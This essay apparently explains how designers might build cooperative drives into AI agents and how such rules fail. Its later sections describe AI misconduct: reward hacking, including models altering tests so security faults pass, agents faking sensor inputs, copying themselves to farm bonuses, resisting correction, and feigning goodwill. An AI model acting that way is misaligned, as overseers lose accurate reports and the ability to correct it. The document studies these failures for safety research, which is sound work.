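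where λ, the empathy weight, runs from 0 to 1. Some agents also kept a detailed model of their partner, which they updated after every round.

Two agents with this model and λ = 0 never both cooperated, and both defected in 96% of rounds. With the same model and λ = 0.6, they both cooperated in 95% of rounds.

The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, the same as at the charger, so we can calculate when A should give way. If B gives way, A scores 3 for giving way and 5(1 − λ) for staying, so giving way is better when λ is above 0.4. If B stays, A scores 5λ for giving way and 1 for staying, so giving way is better when λ is above 0.2. In the simulations, where choices were slightly random, mutual cooperation rose from 20% of rounds at λ = 0.3 to 53% at 0.4 and 83% at 0.5.

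When A's concern for B is between 0.2 and 0.4, the formula makes A give way if B stays, and stay if B gives way. By giving way, A loses 1 and B gains 4 in the first case, while A loses 2 and B gains only 3 in the second. A modest amount of concern could therefore make A yield to the least cooperative robots.

Above 0.4, A should give way whatever B does, which leaves it open to exploitation. When Albarracin and colleagues paired an agent at λ = 0.6 with a selfish one, the empathic agent kept cooperating and earned 4.99 fewer points per round than its partner. The empathic agent could learn that its partner was selfish, but its empathy weight was fixed. The Bayesian Reciprocator avoids this by lowering its empathy weight as it becomes less confident that its partner shares its concern.

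Planning further ahead also increased cooperation. Against tit-for-tat, which repays cooperation, agents that gave their partner's payoff a weight of λ = 0.3 cooperated 47% of the time when they considered one round and 95% when they considered two. The weight was the same in both cases, so the increase came from strategy.

These agents used an internal signal, their prediction of the partner's action, but combined it with facts from the simulator. They observed both players' moves without error and knew exactly what each outcome was worth to the partner, whereas A would have to estimate what a charge is worth to B.

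### Playing against oneself

A needs no information about B's payoffs if its reward depends on how it would treat a copy of itself. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, built such a reward:

R = αU + (1 − α)S.

U is the agent's payoff from a real encounter, and S is the payoff it would get if its policy played against itself. In the main tests, cooperating lowered an agent's own payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by 5, so two cooperators got 4 each and two defectors got 0. If an agent switches from defecting to cooperating, U falls by 1 and S rises by 4, so the switch is worthwhile when 4(1 − α) is greater than α, which means α is below 0.8.

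The agents met in random pairs, and each had a reputation of 0 or 1. A central judge gave a 1 to agents that cooperated with partners rated 1 and refused partners rated 0. In theory this rule can sustain cooperation, but agents that learned only from their real payoffs nearly always ended up defecting. Adding the imagined encounter raised cooperation to as much as 75%. (The best mix is unclear. The paper discusses α as if a high value gave more weight to the imagined encounter, which is the reverse of its formula, and gives the best value as 0.8 in one place and 0.6 in another.)

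The reward didn't specify what the reputation labels, 0 and 1, meant. Some agents learned to cooperate with partners rated 1 and others with partners rated 0, and the two groups often failed to cooperate with each other. When the researchers made 5% of the population fixed agents that cooperated only with partners rated 1, cooperation reached at least 90%. When the agents also had to assign the reputations themselves, the researchers had to make half the population fixed agents to reach 80% cooperation.

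The self-play term uses only internal signals, namely the agent's own policy and payoffs. Of these rewards, it is the closest to a drive to cooperate with similar agents, because it builds the reasoning about exact copies into the reward. But the agent receives that reward whether or not its real partner resembles it. The cooperators' protection from defectors came from the reputations, which the simulator's judge supplied.

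### Making "self" and "other" look alike

Training can also act directly on a network's activations. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) did this in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* to make language models less deceptive. They took the idea from brain studies in which the brains of unusually altruistic people responded more similarly to their own distress and to other people's.

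The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whom they were about. One says that the model wants to steal an item and asks which room it would suggest to itself. The other replaces the model with a character called Bob. The training measures the mean squared difference between the activations at one layer,

loss = average of (a_self − a_other)²,

and adjusts the network to make it smaller. This is a penalty applied during training, so the model doesn't collect a reward for overlap as it acts.

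In the main test, a burglar called Bob asks which room contains an expensive item that both he and the model want to steal. The researchers counted it as deception if the model pointed him to the other room.

| Model | Deceptive answers before training | When told to be honest | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

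The training reduced general ability only slightly. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of 10, the largest drop was from 8.96 to 8.5. The models could still distinguish Bob's beliefs from their own with at least 95% accuracy. The effect carried over to some new stories but not all. In a treasure hunt against Bob, deception fell to zero in the two larger models, while Mistral still deceived him 99.7% of the time.

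These are large effects, but it isn't clear that the models learned to be honest. A model choosing a room for itself would pick the one with the expensive item. If training makes it treat Bob's question like its own, it will name that room to Bob, which is also the honest answer because Bob wants the same item. If Bob asked for the cheap item instead, an honest model would send him to that item's room, but a model that merely treats his question like its own might still name the room with the expensive item.

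The measured overlap was also less consistent than the behaviour. In Gemma, the average difference across one kind of layer didn't change. Carauleanu and colleagues then looked at the attention layers, where the difference fell from 11 to 7.67.

They also trained a simple simulated agent that knew which of two landmarks was the goal and had already learned to lure a follower to the wrong one. For the overlap training, the "self" activations came from situations in which the follower was out of sight, and the "other" activations from the same situations with the follower in view. Afterwards, the agent behaved much like one that had never received a reward for deception. But reducing the difference between these activations trains the network to respond less to the follower, and an agent that ignores its follower will also go straight to the goal. A second term in the training objective kept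 the agent's movements close to its original ones, which limits this problem but doesn't rule it out.

Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios were simple, and that a model might become inconsistent only on the training prompts or deceive itself. They want to test the method on models trained to hide their intentions. It is also unclear whether the overlap would survive further training, since Byrnes argues that ordinary learning separates such representations.

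The method uses only internal signals and no information about a real partner. The owner could apply it to A by pairing "A's battery is low" with "B's battery is low", but would have to stop before A became unable to tell whose battery was charging.

### How much an agent can do

A drive could also reward A for keeping B able to act, whatever B wants to do. One measure of this ability is empowerment. As the introductory survey *Empowerment* (2013) explains, it is the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors receive later. Channel capacity is the most information that a noisy line can carry if the sender chooses its signals as well as possible. In symbols,

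E = max over p(a) of I(A; S′),

where A is the action, S′ is the later sensor reading, I is mutual information and p(a) is the probability of each action.

Suppose a robot can move one square north, south, east or west, and its sensors show where it ends up. In an open yard, its four moves lead to four different places, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a dead end, three of the moves leave it where it was and one takes it out, so its empowerment is 1 bit. If its battery is flat, every action has the same result and its empowerment is zero. Unreliable controls also reduce empowerment. If a faulty motor swaps the two outcomes in the dead end one time in ten, empowerment there falls from 1 bit to about 0.53.

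The result depends on what the designer counts. Two moves in the open yard can end in nine different places, which gives log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) counts whole paths instead of endpoints. There are 16 possible paths, which gives 4 bits, the maximum for two moves with four options each. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) has the designer select which parts of the future state matter, so a robot's working horn adds nothing to the result if only location is selected.

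Papers also differ in what they measure the effect on. Some use the agent's own sensors, while others, such as *Efficient Empowerment* (2015), use the state of the world. A robot that has learned what its actions usually lead to can estimate the sensor version as an internal signal.

Empowerment measures what an agent could do, so an agent can maximise it without using every option. For example, a robot might value standing where it could jump off a cliff, but still not jump.

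### Keeping someone else's options open

*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposes empowerment as a substitute for Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which tell robots to protect humans, obey them and preserve themselves. Because words such as "harm" are hard to connect to a robot's sensors, Salge and Polani suggest that a robot should keep up three quantities: its own empowerment, the human's empowerment, and the influence that the human's actions can have on the robot's sensors. The third is meant to keep the robot close and predictable enough for the human to direct it.

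In one simulation, a laser blocks a person's way but doesn't harm the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, so a robot that maximised it would block the laser and let the person pass. The robot has this incentive only when the person is near the beam. It would also avoid standing right next to the person, where it would be in the way.

Salge and Polani's proposal replaces "harm" with a quantity that a program can calculate, the person's empowerment. To compute it, the robot still has to detect the human and then model what they can do, what they can perceive and how the world will respond. Salge and Polani acknowledge that this is difficult. Their examples are proofs of principle in which the simulation supplied the facts about the human.

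A also has to look far enough ahead. If it considers only B's next three moves, B has the same options with 10% charge as with 90%, so A has no reason to unplug. A longer horizon would fix this, but the number of possible action sequences grows very quickly with its length.

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted a measure that a helper could learn by watching. They reward the helper for the choices open to another agent, the leader, and measure these in three ways:

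- the number of states the leader can reach in n steps;
- the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, which is high when many states are about equally likely;
- the entropy of the leader's next action.

Unlike empowerment, these measures use the leader's actual behaviour, so the helper doesn't have to work out the best possible use of every action.

In one test, the leader had to get through a door to reach an apple, and only the helper could hold the door open, by standing on a switch. The helper learned to do this when it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future. In another test, the door was already open and the apple was in a dead end. A helper that looked only a short way ahead but still valued the future kept the leader from the apple by blocking the entrance, because the leader would have had few options inside.

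The last measure did well in harder tasks. In a game where two agents could collect an apple only by standing on different sides of it, a helper rewarded for the leader's choices did about as well as one rewarded for the apples. In a game of tag, three such helpers protected the leader better than helpers that shared the leader's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this was because the leader's choices changed at every step, while its reward changed mostly when someone caught it.

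But this measure treats decisiveness as a lack of choice. The entropy is 2 bits if a leader is equally likely to take any of four actions, but only 0.24 bits if it takes one of them 97% of the time, even though all four are still available. Robot B would seem to have hardly any choice when it drives straight to the charger with a low battery, and A might raise its own score by making B hesitate.

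In the door tests, the simulator gave the helper both agents' positions. For the apple and tag games, the researchers calculated the reward directly from the leader's policy, which the simulator also supplied. They did this to test the reward separately from estimating it. Outside a simulator, A would have to estimate it by watching B in many situations.

### What the drives would need on the street

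The setup of each experiment also fixed whom the drive applied to. Most had a single partner or a small group of known agents, and the overlap prompts named Bob. None of these rewards includes a check for whether the other party is an agent like the program itself, so the owner would have to add a similarity detector to every drive in this table.

| Drive | What it read | What robot A would need |
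|---|---|---|
| Imitation, influence or anticipation (Fernando and colleagues) | The agent's own sensors and actions | A way to tell its own effects from B's, and training with many partners |
| Shared energy deficit (Yoshida and Man) | The partner's true energy level, from the simulator | A trustworthy report of B's charge, or a predictor that estimates it |
| Empathy weight (Albarracin and colleagues) | A prediction of the partner's move, with exact moves and payoffs from the simulator | A way to tell whether B gave way, and an estimate of what a charge is worth to B |
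| Self-play (Anastassacos and colleagues) | The agent's own policy and payoffs, with reputations from the simulator | A model of two copies of A meeting at a charger, and someone to keep reputations |
| Self-other overlap (Carauleanu and colleagues) | Activations in the program's own network | Paired inputs that differ only in whether they concern A or B |
| Another's empowerment (Salge and Polani) | The human's position, possible actions and sensors, from the simulator | A model of what B can do and sense, with a horizon long enough to include running out of charge |
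| Another's choices (Franzmeyer and colleagues) | The leader's position or policy, from the simulator | Enough observations of B to estimate where it might go next |

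## How can a program satisfy a sensor-level rule without cooperating?

Even if the owner installs everything A was missing, including a detector for similar robots and a predictor that estimates B's charge, A's bonus still depends on readings. The readings that earn the bonus can occur without any robot giving way. A rival may learn how to produce them, or A may discover how by chance during training.

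### The argument from identical inputs

The empty shell that sends B's greeting is one case of a general problem. Let w be a world in which A really gives way to B, and w′ a world that contains only an imitation of the encounter. If h(w) is A's record in world w, then for any sensor-level rule D:

1. If h(w) = h(w′), then D(h(w)) = D(h(w′)).
2. So if cooperation and imitation lead to the same records with the same probabilities, they have the same expected score.

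Whatever D we choose, A will at best be indifferent between cooperating and perfectly imitating cooperation. An imperfect imitation can be worse for the owner, because it only has to match the parts of the record that D reads. If it also takes less time than cooperating, A makes more deliveries and earns the same bonus, so training favours the imitation.

The argument doesn't show that A will fake anything. If A can't produce a convincing imitation, its best way to earn the bonus may be to give way. *Environmental goals*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes a program that should put an apricot on a plate. A person watches the plate and presses a reward button when they see an apricot. This works as long as only a real apricot leads to a press. It may fail once the program can easily make fake apricots, take control of the button, change how the button connects to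 its inputs, or write to those inputs directly. So a rule may pass every test while the program has few options, then fail when it has more.

The argument is also weaker when A does the faking, because A's record includes its own actions. If a rival wheels up the shell, A does what it would have done for B, and the two records can match. But if A drives up to a life-size poster of a robot and sends itself a greeting, its record contains those commands. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses this fact to show that a rule over the full history can in principle prevent an agent from benefiting by corrupting its inputs. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, the rule can reward the agent only as long as it has followed that policy. In the paper's example, a program on a grid is rewarded only if it steps up, steps right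 and then stops, which pushes a diamond into the goal area.

Everitt and colleagues concede that such a rule has little practical use, since a designer who knew the right policy could install it directly. The rule also wouldn't help with the shell, because if A can't tell the shell from B, no policy reliably gives way to the right one.

### Three rules at the charger

The owner might try rewarding A with b when A gives way to something that looks like A, sends the fingerprint of A's software, or behaves like A. The fingerprint is a short number computed from a program file, and it almost certainly changes if anyone edits the file. For the behaviour rule, A compares how the other robot moves with how A moved in similar situations.

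| A gives way to whatever... | A rival sends an impostor | A alters its own inputs | A makes copies of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| looks like A | The rival repaints its robot | A parks facing a mirrored shop window | The copies look right if they use the same make of body |
| sends the fingerprint of A's software | The rival records the number and sends it again | A receives its own transmission | The copies send the number truthfully |
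| behaves like A | The impostor imitates A until it badly needs the charger | A sits still, so parked objects match it | The copies match A closely |

Anyone who has heard the fingerprint number can repeat it, even though the fingerprint rule refers to the software itself and so seems stronger than the appearance rule. The owner could prevent this by having A send a fresh random number each time and accept only an answer calculated from it with a secret key inside the other robot. A correct answer shows that something with the key answered, but not what software will decide whether to give way, since a fleet robot that a rival bought and reprogrammed might still have its key. A tamper-proof chip that checked which software was running would reveal a change like that, but two robots with the same software may still have opposite instructions.

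The behaviour rule is the hardest for an impostor to exploit. To pass as A, the impostor has to give way at least when A is watching, and while it does, the owner gets the cooperation the rule was meant to produce. The rule fails if the impostor later stops giving way, or if the situation that matters is unlike any that A has observed.

But the behaviour rule has its own weakness, because A can game it by changing how A itself behaves. If A stays motionless all morning, a wheelie bin behaves very much as A does. The rule therefore rewards A for becoming similar to whatever is nearby as well as for finding similar partners, though the owner may have expected only the latter.

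Copies cause a different problem, because the detector makes no mistake. Suppose A can ask the depot to load its software into idle robots. Two of these robots could take turns at the charger all day, each reversing away as the other arrives. If the bonus b is 3, a robot that gives way in one ordinary meeting a day, where the other robot does the same, scores 3 for deliveries and 3 for the bonus. Two copies that swap places every ten minutes for eight hours make 48 swaps, so each earns 24 bonuses worth 72 points and delivers nothing. Both stay near half charge, so even the owner's original condition on the battery gauge holds every time.

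Better sensors wouldn't help, because every reading is correct. The partners are similar, and each does give way. The problem is that the rule counts acts of giving way, while the owner wanted robots to share a scarce charger when both had work to do. A daily limit on bonuses would reduce the damage. Rewarding only courtesy to robots that already existed would also help, but A would need a trustworthy register to know which those were. Copies would be even more useful to A if the robots voted on which of them had behaved well, because A could create a majority.

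### The delusion box

In the middle column of the table, A gains by changing what reaches its own sensors. In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied an extreme version of this. They imagined a device, the delusion box, that sits between the world and an agent's inputs. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and also a program d for the box to run. If the world sends the observation oᵉ, the agent receives

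o = d(oᵉ).

At first the box passes everything through unchanged. The agent doesn't know for certain that it has such a box, but it can find out by experimenting.

The simplest agent they consider receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation. Let P be the probability it assigns to having a delusion box, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using one. If it programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step, it can expect at least P. If it doesn't, it can expect at most r̄ if the box exists and 1 if it doesn't, or

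P · r̄ + (1 − P).

The agent therefore uses the box once P rises above 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner. If it expects an average reward of 0.6 from doing the real task, that threshold is about 71%. If it expects only 0.2, the threshold is about 56%. So agents that do badly at the real task have the strongest reason to delude themselves.

A second agent has a goal defined by its observations, and the goal's value halves with each step of delay. Suppose the goal takes five steps to achieve, but the box can display the right observations in two. The agent then uses the box once P exceeds 2²⁻⁵, or one eighth. A third agent, whose goal is to predict its inputs, programs the box to show something easy to predict. Only the fourth, whose goal is to learn as much as possible about its environment, avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing from a sequence it wrote itself.

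A drive to cooperate that is computed from radio messages, camera frames and wheel counts resembles the second agent's goal. The first agent can overwrite its reward and still see the rest of the world, but the second has to replace its observations, which blinds it. Everitt and colleagues point out that this gives some protection when an agent and its reward function share the same sensors, because the agent needs the information. If A fills its radio log with fake greetings, it may miss a real message about a closed road. The owner would lose this protection by giving the reward function a separate camera that A never uses for navigation.

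Ring and Orseau also consider a world that can change the agent's code. In a simplified case, they argue that an ideal reward-maximiser with a delusion box acts exactly like an agent that aims only to preserve its own code. The box already provides the maximum reward, so the agent can lose reward only if something changes its code. A robot in that position would care about B only as a threat to its code or a means of protecting it.

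These arguments concern ideal agents that no computer could run, and Ring and Orseau say most of them are not rigorous proofs. Unlike a poster or a mirrored window, the box can imitate anything, and the agent gives up nothing by using it. But the result doesn't depend on a mistake in the agent's reasoning, since each of the first three agents understands its situation and does what its utility function rewards.

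### Scoring the model instead of the sensors

One response is to build only agents that seek knowledge. Hibbard rejected this as too specialised, since people want AI systems to do many other things. He proposed a model-based utility function instead, which scores variables in the program's learned model of the world.

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of wanting his dogs to be happy. He judges whether they are happy from his mental model, not from what he can see at the moment. The dogs are out of sight, but he is confident that they are in the kitchen, and because he can't hear them, he believes they are resting. Watching a film changes his model of a make-believe world but not his beliefs about the dogs. A program that worked this way would gain nothing from watching a film of a robot charging.

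The worked example with the hidden variable r also contains a delusion box, which lets the program overwrite its observations. The environment has three true-or-false variables, which run through a cycle of seven combinations with a 1% chance of a slip at each step. The program sees two of them and scores 1 whenever its action matches the third. It can guess the hidden variable correctly 99% of the time if it leaves both observations alone, but only 50% of the time if it keeps overwriting them. Hibbard proves that a program that has learned the correct model will never choose to overwrite them.

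This proof relies on a goal that rewards correct guesses, so being blind directly lowers the program's score. With a drive to help B, by contrast, A's utility would rise when its model represents B as charging, whether or not A looks. Evaluating each plan with its current model would deter A from faking. If A considers parking in front of the poster, that model predicts that B's battery will stay flat, so the plan scores badly. A then has no reason to deceive itself, but it has a reason to check on B only if the answer would help it choose what to do.

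Hibbard accepts that an error in the model becomes an error in the utility function. In his example, an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself while trying to dry its hair. A might likewise mistake the empty shell for a robot, so the method can discourage A from fooling itself but can't guarantee that A won't be fooled.

A designer who wants to correct such errors faces a further problem. Suppose A has been giving way to shells for months, and an update to its model would reveal what they are. Under A's current utility function, this behavior is good, and the update would end it. Hibbard warns that an agent might therefore try to remove the updates from its own design.

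### Goals about the environment

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, look for a way to teach a program a goal about its environment from examples. Their program should make sure someone gets a sandwich for lunch. It has a camera, a scale and a button that a person presses when there is food in the room. Taylor and colleagues don't expect adding more sensors to work for highly capable systems, which might find a way to fool all the sensors at once.

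They suggest picking a state G in which there is certainly a sandwich in the room, for example because someone has just put one there. The program learns a summary φ that turns any state of the world, as its model represents it, into a short list of numbers. The utility of a state S is then

U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖²,

so it is highest when the summary of S is the same as the summary of G. The method depends on finding a φ that separates real sandwiches from fake ones.

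Suppose the program puts a photograph of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock on the scale, and tricks the person into pressing the button. The current readings match G, but they would stop matching if the program moved the camera. If φ has to help predict what the program would observe after various actions, it will probably give the photograph and the sandwich different summaries. At the charger, only a real robot drives off with a full battery, so a φ that predicted what happens next could also distinguish it from a shell, even if the two looked identical on arrival.

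But suppose the program unplugs its sensors and connects itself to a simulated room that responds correctly to everything it does. No future observation would show that the room is fake. Taylor and colleagues suggest also considering what the program could have observed earlier. Just before entering the simulation, it could have looked around and found no sandwich, so the summary at that moment should be far from φ(G). If φ can change only gradually, it can't jump to φ(G) a moment later. They think this is worth exploring but had not yet formalised or tested it. A limit on sudden changes also doesn't obviously stop a program that builds the fake room in small steps.

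Taylor and colleagues note that making a sandwich is probably easier than simulating a room, so a program is more likely to build a simulation when the real task is very hard. In the charger case, reversing two metres is easy, so A would gain nothing by simulating a street to avoid it. The owner has more to fear from fakes that are as easy to make as a poster.

Arbital describes a more direct approach of training a program not to tamper. The designers would repeatedly give the program new abilities, each of which opened an easier way to fake the reward, and use an extra signal to mark those rewards as fake. Later they would switch the signal off and see whether the program had learned to avoid fakes in general. In a comment on the entry, Yudkowsky doubts that this is enough, because the program may only have learned to avoid one kind of interference of its own making, and may not respond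 well if someone else interferes with its reward button. At the charger, the rival with the shell does the interfering, so A could pass the training and still give way to every impostor.

### When the program can change the rule

A might also change the code that calculates its bonus. Everitt and colleagues distinguish this from corrupting the inputs, and illustrate it with a program that should gather diamonds. Its reward code mistakenly favours rocks, but passing the user corrects this. The program can also edit the code. An ordinary reward-maximiser edits it to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

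The main remedy is to have the agent judge every plan with its current reward function. If A considers deleting the condition about radio messages so that every reversal earns reward, its current function doesn't count the extra reward. This removes the reason to cheat, but it can create a reason to resist correction. In the diamond example, an agent that anticipates how new code would change its later choices avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues therefore also describe an agent that plans as if its reward function would never change. This agent has no reason to avoid the user, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds. A's owner would probably want this second design, because the first definition of "similar" is likely to be wrong.

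Another approach is to treat the owner's feedback as evidence about what the owner wants. Under certain assumptions, the agent's only reason to influence that feedback is to make it more informative. This would help with a word like "similar", because A would want to know which kind of similarity the owner meant. But Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent might interrogate people forcefully. The designer also has to specify how feedback relates to what people want, and the agent may ignore a genuine correction if that specification is wrong.

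They also analyse Hibbard's proposal to base rewards on the agent's beliefs. The reward function can misinterpret those beliefs when the model changes. One model might represent 90% confidence that B is charging as (0.9, 0.1), and its successor might list the same two possibilities in the opposite order. If nobody updates the reward function, A will start earning its bonus for leaving B with a flat battery.

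Most of these results assume that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. That assumption is doubtful for a cooperative drive, because programs that read each other's code can cooperate only when each one's rule is visible to the other. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent whose reward function is visible to others may want to change it to convince them that it is inclined to cooperate. The owner might be pleased if A really installed such a drive. But A would gain just as much, and remain free to stay plugged in, if it could show the others a reward function that it didn't run.

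None of these designs improves the original rule. Everitt and colleagues leave open how to specify a good reward function, and their definition of tampering excludes agents that merely exploit a bad one, such as the two copies that swap places at the charger all day.

### A partner that learns to seem cooperative

So far B has been honest, but B has a reward function too. Suppose each robot rates the other after every meeting, and a good rating raises the other's score. B is then rewarded for convincing A of its goodwill, whether or not it has any. If B finds an easier way to get good ratings during training, the training will reinforce that instead. A's owner can retrain A to notice the trick, but B can then learn another, and both robots may end up skilled at deception and suspicious of everyone.

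Many people really are kind despite facing the same temptation, perhaps because it is hard to fake kindness for years. Kind behaviour is evidence of goodwill if faking it would lose the pretender more than it could gain. This condition can fail for a robot. Suppose B gives up two deliveries a day for nine days to keep up the pretence, then takes an uninterrupted charge worth 30 deliveries on the tenth, the busiest day of the year. B has lost 18 deliveries and gained 30. Because B can choose when to stop pretending, A can't rely on an average over ordinary days. The condition is harder to meet when chargers are scarce, which is when the owner most wants the robots to give way.

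### What current models do

Researchers can study such behaviour in software work without building a delusion box. Automatic tests serve as the sensor-level rule, and a program that does its job is the world state the tests stand in for. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend, and current language models do it often enough to measure.

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave five Claude models 348 programming tasks whose tests a model could pass only by violating the written instructions. The prompt warned against doing so, but four of the models still cheated on 28% to 30% of the tasks. Fable 5, the strongest model, cheated on 18%.

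The researchers then let each model write notes for itself during ten sessions of legitimate repair work. In those sessions, the code was right and the test was out of date, so updating the test was correct. When the models did the contradictory tasks with these notes, Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29% to 74%. The rates for Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.7 rose by 16 and 19 percentage points, and Fable 5's hardly changed. In a separate set of cases, the test was right and a safeguard in the code, such as an access check, was broken. In the 27 of these cases that affected security, three of the models with notes altered the test 77% to 80% of the time so that it no longer caught the fault. Without notes, they did so at most 15% of the time.

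Updating a test that disagrees with the code was right in the first setting and harmful in the second, but both ended with a report that everything passes. Someone who reads only that report can't tell the two settings apart. The models could have, because the instructions or documentation showed what the code should do. These failures therefore come from using a learned procedure outside the situation where it was right, not from identical inputs. A robot that learned to reverse after a greeting in the depot could make the same mistake on the street.

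Asking for good behaviour in plain English doesn't reliably help. In one test described in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by the AI risk research institute MIRI, the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt and 95% with a request to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. An owner who replaces a formula with the sentence "give way in the spirit of the rule" may therefore not get better behaviour.

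Cheating also spoils the measurements that people use to judge these systems. The evaluator METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR's estimate for this model is 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR treats the attempts to cheat. METR found that the model cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested.

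Not every model behaves like this on every test. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 leading models multi-step tasks with shortcuts available, such as skipping a check or interfering with the scoring code, and the lowest exploitation rate was 0%. A low rate is encouraging, but it may not carry over to shortcuts the test didn't include.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports the finding most relevant to a built-in drive. The researchers trained versions of an open model, gpt-oss-20b, first to have a particular character and then on programming tasks that rewarded hacking. The character training didn't prevent reward hacking on new tasks. None of these experiments involved a drive to cooperate, but this one suggests that good dispositions may not last if later training rewards something else. So the owner can't rely on installing a drive in A once while continuing to reward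 deliveries that A makes by ignoring that drive.

A single lapse may also last much longer if A can modify its own software. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that such agents keep the changes they make to the code around the model and pass them on to later versions, so faults can accumulate. If A weakened its detector for similar robots, every later version could inherit the weaker detector.

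## Whom does a rule based on similarity leave out?

Suppose nobody fakes similarity and A's detector for similar agents never makes a mistake. A is charging when a woman arrives on a mobility scooter with a flat battery and asks for the socket. The detector classifies her as unlike A, so A earns no bonus for giving way and stays plugged in. An hour later B arrives with its battery three quarters full, and A unplugs at once because B is similar to it.

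She would score low on most of the similarity measures the owner might choose. She has no code to compare with A's. Language models learn from human writing, so they behave like people in some ways, but a model's behaviour will nearly always be closer to that of another copy of itself. The activity inside the copy's network is probably closer too. The agents most similar to an AI are other AIs, so a more accurate detector would exclude people more reliably.

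An owner who only wants robots to queue properly can add a separate rule for people. The omission is more serious if a designer wants similarity to be the main reason a powerful AI cares about anyone else.

### Concern in proportion to connection

In *Eigenism* (2026), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, tries to base concern on shared information in a way that includes people. He had argued in the lecture slides *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2024) that competition would make advanced AIs "egoistic+nepotistic", so that they favour themselves and their kin. He now accepts this favouritism and looks for a way to make people count as kin.

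His proposal is that an agent should try to maximise

S = Σ c(i) · w(i),

where w(i) is the wellbeing of individual i and c(i) is i's connectedness to the agent. An egoist sets c to 1 for itself and 0 for everyone else. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total wellbeing, sets c to 1 for every being that can feel. Hendrycks wants something in between, and defines connectedness as the share of the agent's identity that an individual carries. By identity he means a pattern of information, such as memories, values and skills.

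If the pattern consists of independent items, then

c(i) = (1/H) · Σ H(X)/n(X).

The sum runs over the items X that i shares with the agent. H(X) is the size of an item in bits, H is the size of the whole pattern, and n(X) is the number of individuals that hold the item. All the holders of an item therefore split the credit for it equally. (The general version uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors.)

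Suppose an AI has four items of one bit each. One is the memory of a private conversation, which only the AI and one user hold. The other three are generic skills, which 1,000 models hold, including this one. For simplicity, suppose the user has none of these skills. The AI's connectedness to itself is then (1/4)(1/2 + 3/1,000) = 0.12575, its connectedness to the user is (1/4)(1/2) = 0.125, and its connectedness to each other model is (1/4)(3/1,000) = 0.00075.

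| | Share of the AI's items | Connectedness after splitting the credit |
|---|---|---|
| The AI itself | 1 | 0.12575 |
| The user | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Each of the 999 other models | 0.75 | 0.00075 |
| A stranger with none of the items | 0 | 0 |

By a plain count of shared items, each of the other models matters three times as much as the user. Splitting the credit reverses this ranking, making the user matter about 167 times as much as any one of the other models.

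Hendrycks also argues for the discount on the grounds that an AI loses almost nothing if it makes a thousand copies of itself for a job and then deletes 999. A library with a thousand copies of *Hamlet* could likewise shred all but one and still have the play. The discount would also remove much of the benefit of making copies to collect bonuses at the charger, because more identical copies would have to share the same credit.

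But the 999 other models together still account for about 75% of the connectedness, six times the user's share. Suppose that these models have wellbeing, and that a policy gives each of them one unit of wellbeing and takes five units from the user. The models' gains raise the AI's score by 0.749 and the user's loss lowers it by 0.625, so the AI should support the policy. Hendrycks expects stable value systems to filter out generic items. That would leave the AI and the user with half the connectedness each, but someone has to decide which items are generic.

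### Close users and strangers

Hendrycks uses the formula to propose what he calls identity engineering. He advises designers to let each AI build a long private history with particular people, so that harming them would mean losing part of itself. He therefore treats personalisation and privacy as safety features. If a company fed private conversations back into a model that serves everybody, the memories would soon have many holders and the user's share would shrink. He regards a single model that treats hundreds of millions of users alike as "a moral stranger with immense power".

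People the AI has never met get very little, because whatever they share with it, they share with billions of others. Hendrycks estimates the connectedness of a typical person to the people and animals around them, and includes an AI companion on the assumption that it is sentient:

| | Connectedness of each | Total for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Self | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| Spouse | 0.093 | 0.093 |
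| Close AI companion | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| Best friend | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Family dog | 0.0038 | 0.0038 |
| 300 million strangers from the same culture | 7.5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0022 |
| 7.8 billion foreign strangers | 6.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.0049 |

A commenter in the forum discussion *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* noticed that the dog has about three quarters of the weight of all the foreign strangers combined, and more weight than all the strangers in the person's own culture. Hendrycks says the estimates are only illustrative and rest on informed guesses, but he expects their general shape to hold, with dense concern at the centre that tapers off without reaching zero.

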